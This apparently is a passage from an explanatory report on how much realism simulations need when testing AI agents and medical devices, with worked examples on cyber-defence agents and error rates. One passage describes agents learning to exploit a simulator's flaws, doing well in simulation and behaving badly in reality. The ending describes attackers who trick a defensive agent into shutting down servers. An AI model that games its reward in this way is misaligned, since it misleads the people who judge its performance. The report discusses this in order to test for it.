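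The simulation agreed with physical bending tests to within 5 per cent, and predicted that the extra holes would change the plate's performance by less than 0.2 per cent. The predicted change is much smaller than the possible error, so the conclusion holds only if the simulation makes nearly the same error for both designs, which is plausible because the plates are similar. Park and Lee did not bend any plates with the extra holes, and they acknowledge that doing so would add useful evidence.

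Published research often falls short of the standard. Parvinian and colleagues found no clear link between how researchers used a simulated patient and how much evidence they gave for it. Researchers who modified an older simulation rarely checked that it still worked for the new purpose. Some researchers also reported how well a simulation fitted patient data without making clear whether they had built it with the same data.

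The FDA's 2023 guidance covers simulations based on physical or biological mechanisms and excludes those that rely purely on machine learning. It would therefore cover the equations in the diabetes simulator but not a language model that plays a patient. But the same basic reasoning applies to AI models. According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry*, the agency also tells drug companies that rely on an AI model to start with the question, the context of use and the risk.

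The Pentagon also accredits simulations for a particular use. The F-35's combat simulator could therefore pass with known deficiencies, which is reasonable if none of them could change the conclusions the test agencies meant to draw. But the F-35's testers accredited a simulator that they needed to finish their own tests, whereas a device manufacturer has to convince the FDA.

### Three decisions

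The same reasoning gives very different requirements for three decisions about AI systems:

| Decision | Influence of the simulation | Harm if the decision is wrong | What has to be realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose three of ten models for further testing | High | Low | The order of the models |
| Let an insulin controller into a clinical trial | High | High | Episodes of low glucose |
| Let a defensive agent shut down servers | Depends on the other tests | High | False alarms and the cost of downtime |

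When a developer screens ten models, a mistake mostly wastes time. Only the order matters, and it doesn't have to be perfect. If the simulated and real scores are roughly normally distributed and have a correlation of ρ across the models, then

share of pairs in the wrong order = ½ − arcsin(ρ) ÷ π

With a correlation of 0.8, this is about 20 per cent, or 9 of the 45 pairs. Most of those 9 will be pairs of models of similar quality, and the developer has a better chance of keeping the best model by keeping three instead of one. But suppose a government uses the same scores to decide which models are too weak to need a full safety test. If it decides wrongly, a dangerous model could be released without that test, so the government would need much better evidence that low scores in the simulation mean low ability in reality.

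For the insulin controller, the decision depends on dangerous extremes of blood sugar. The first version of the diabetes simulator missed about half of the episodes of low blood sugar, so it was a poor basis for judging safety, although it could have helped a developer compare two controllers' average results. If the simulation had replaced the supervised trial as well as the animal tests, it would also have needed to cover exercise, illness and patients' mistakes.

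The defensive agent needs a very low error rate because it makes so many decisions. An agent that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day. If it wrongly shuts down a server in 1 decision out of 1,000, it will do so about three times a day. To do so only once a month, it could make that mistake in no more than 1 of 86,400 decisions. A simulator that estimates the error rate at zero when it is really 0.1 per cent is very accurate by most standards, but would badly mislead the company.

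Checking such a low error rate would also take 90 days on a single network. If each decision is independent, testers need about 259,000 decisions without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 86,400. The company might do better to change the decision. It could let the agent disconnect laptops on its own but require a person to approve the shutdown of a server. A wrong recommendation would then do less harm, and the company would need less evidence that the simulation is faithful.

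### The case for less detail

The Swedish study of defensive agents shows how much time a simple simulator can save. On one copy of the cyber range that Nyberg and colleagues used, training an agent would have taken

2,000,000 steps × 30 seconds = 60 million seconds, or about 694 days

The range also needed half an hour to settle before each two-hour episode, which raises the total to about 868 days. The researchers ran 16 simulations in parallel. Doing the same with the range would have cut the time to 54 days but required 592 virtual machines. Training two kinds of agent five times each, to allow for chance differences between runs, would have taken almost 24 years on a single copy. The 134 episodes in the evaluation needed only about two weeks of running time. A realistic environment can therefore be practical for testing an agent even when it is far too slow for training one.

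A simple simulator also makes it easier to find out why an agent failed. On a full cyber range, the cause may be the agent's policy, the monitoring software, a command that never arrived or a fault in the attacker. Hicks and colleagues recommend starting with the smallest version of the problem that keeps its basic structure. At that stage, a fixed, predictable attacker makes errors easier to trace. Researchers can then add realism step by step until they reach the full problem.

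Extra detail can make a simulation less trustworthy. Viceconti and colleagues point out that a more complex simulation usually has more parameters, some of them poorly known, and that the complexity can hide basic mistakes. Taylor and colleagues compare two curves fitted to the same noisy measurements. The more complicated curve fits them more closely, but that doesn't make it more likely to represent the system that produced them.

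### The case for more detail

The main danger of a simple simulator is that an agent will learn to exploit its flaws. A fast simulator makes this more likely because the agent can make millions of attempts, and some may reveal an action that works only in the simulator. Hicks and colleagues warn that such an agent may perform very well in simulation and then behave badly and unpredictably in the real world. More training in the same simulator won't help, since the agent is already doing what the simulator rewards.

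Designers also need to know which details are unimportant before leaving them out. One study that Parvinian and colleagues reviewed tested a device that gives fluids to patients who have lost blood. The simulated patients produced no urine, which could have affected the amount of fluid in their bodies and therefore the results. A more precise model of the heart would not have fixed this. Taylor and colleagues likewise say that in physical simulations generally, including the relevant processes often matters more than close numerical agreement.

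However, Hicks and colleagues advise designers who need more realism to be cautious about building a custom simulator of medium fidelity, halfway between a simple simulator and a full emulation. It may contain a lot of unnecessary detail and still fail to match how the real system behaves. They prefer to check a simple simulator directly against real software, comparing what the agent sees, which of its actions are possible, what those actions do and how the simulator rewards them.

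### Finding the details that matter

The most direct way to find out whether a detail matters is to remove it, rerun the test and see whether the decision changes. When researchers stopped a simulated robot from sliding along walls, for example, the simulator predicted much more accurately which robot programs worked in reality. If a detail changes every score but not the decision, the tester can leave it out.

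In the Swedish experiment, adding simulated staff did not change the ranking of the four automated defenders (one of which did nothing) against either attacker. A tester who wanted only to rank the defenders could therefore have left the staff out. But a company deciding whether to use any of the defenders would need to include the staff, because the staff caused so many false alarms. The ranking did change with the attacker's strategy, so ranking the defenders would still require more than one attacker.

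Testing one feature at a time can miss how features interact. For example, the staff mattered much less with the exploratory attacker, so a researcher who used only that attacker would have underestimated the staff's effect. Testing *k* features separately requires *k* + 1 versions of the environment (7 for six features), while testing every combination requires 2^*k* (64 for six features). Nyberg and colleagues set the staff, the attacker and the number of machines at random before each episode and separated their effects statistically, which let them study all three in the same set of runs.

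These comparisons need many runs if the effect is small. Testers need nearly 400 runs of each version to distinguish reliably between success rates of 50 and 60 per cent, but fewer than 40 of each to distinguish between 50 and 80 per cent. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run on the Zero Energy range, the first comparison would cost about $130,000 and the second about $13,000. A feature may still matter even if a small study finds no significant difference.

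Removing a feature from the test shows how much an agent's score depends on it. To find out what the agent learnt from that feature during training, researchers have to train another agent without it, as the Swedish researchers did with false alarms. Neither experiment can reveal the importance of a feature that nobody thought to include. To find such features, researchers have to run the agent in a more realistic environment and investigate any surprises.

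### Testing in stages

A developer can combine the speed of a simple simulator with the realism of a live trial by testing in stages. Suppose a company has ten defensive agents. It first runs each one through thousands of simulated attacks, varying the attackers and networks, and keeps the best three. Each of these then defends an emulated network in 30 two-hour episodes. With half an hour for the network to settle before each episode, testing the three agents takes just over nine days on one copy of the network, compared with a month for all ten.

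The agent that does best on the emulated network then moves to the live one, where at first it can only recommend actions. Security staff record which recommendations they would have accepted. This shows how often the agent raises false alarms about real employees, without shutting down anybody's computer. If the results are good, the company can let the agent disconnect a few unimportant machines, then gradually give it more authority.

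The company should also use the live results to calibrate the simulations in the earlier stages. If the agent raises three times as many false alarms on the live network as on the emulated one, the company can make the simulated staff more realistic and retrain the agent. It can then use the corrected simulator to screen later agents that work in a similar way.

The British defence laboratory Dstl has supported several environments that could serve as such stages, including the PrimAITE simulator and the partly physical PalisAIDE. Hicks and colleagues also list Yawning Titan, an abstract simulator for quick experiments, and Imaginary Yak, which emulates a network with containers and virtual machines. The engineering needed to move an agent from PrimAITE to PalisAIDE suggests that changing stages can take substantial work even when the same organisation supports both.

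Staged testing can discard the best agent in the first stage, for example if the test is too short to reward an agent that can keep working for hours. To find out how often this happens, the company could send one randomly chosen reject to the next stage along with the winners. If the reject does as well as the winners, the first stage is a poor filter. The company should also expect the winners' scores to fall somewhat in the next stage, because some of them won the first partly by luck.

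Rare failures can pass through every stage unnoticed. Suppose an agent shuts down the whole network once in every 1,000 two-hour periods. It would do this about four times a year, but it would probably get through 30 episodes on the emulated network without doing it once. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure, testers would need about 3,000 episodes, or 312 days on one copy. If they already know what triggers the failure, they can create that condition deliberately and calculate

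chance of failure = chance of the condition × chance of failure under that condition

The first number has to come from records of the real network, but the simulator can help with the second. The method doesn't help if nobody knows what the trigger is.

Opponents who adapt can also make a live trial out of date. An agent might perform well for three months against ordinary intruders, but an attacker who learns how it works could then deliberately set off false alarms so that it shuts down the company's servers. The earlier results would still be accurate, but only for attackers who had not studied the agent. Hicks and colleagues suggest training attackers and defenders against each other, which prepares the agent for some of these tactics. The company could also pay security experts to attack the finished agent, and repeat the exercise whenever the agent or the known methods of attack change.
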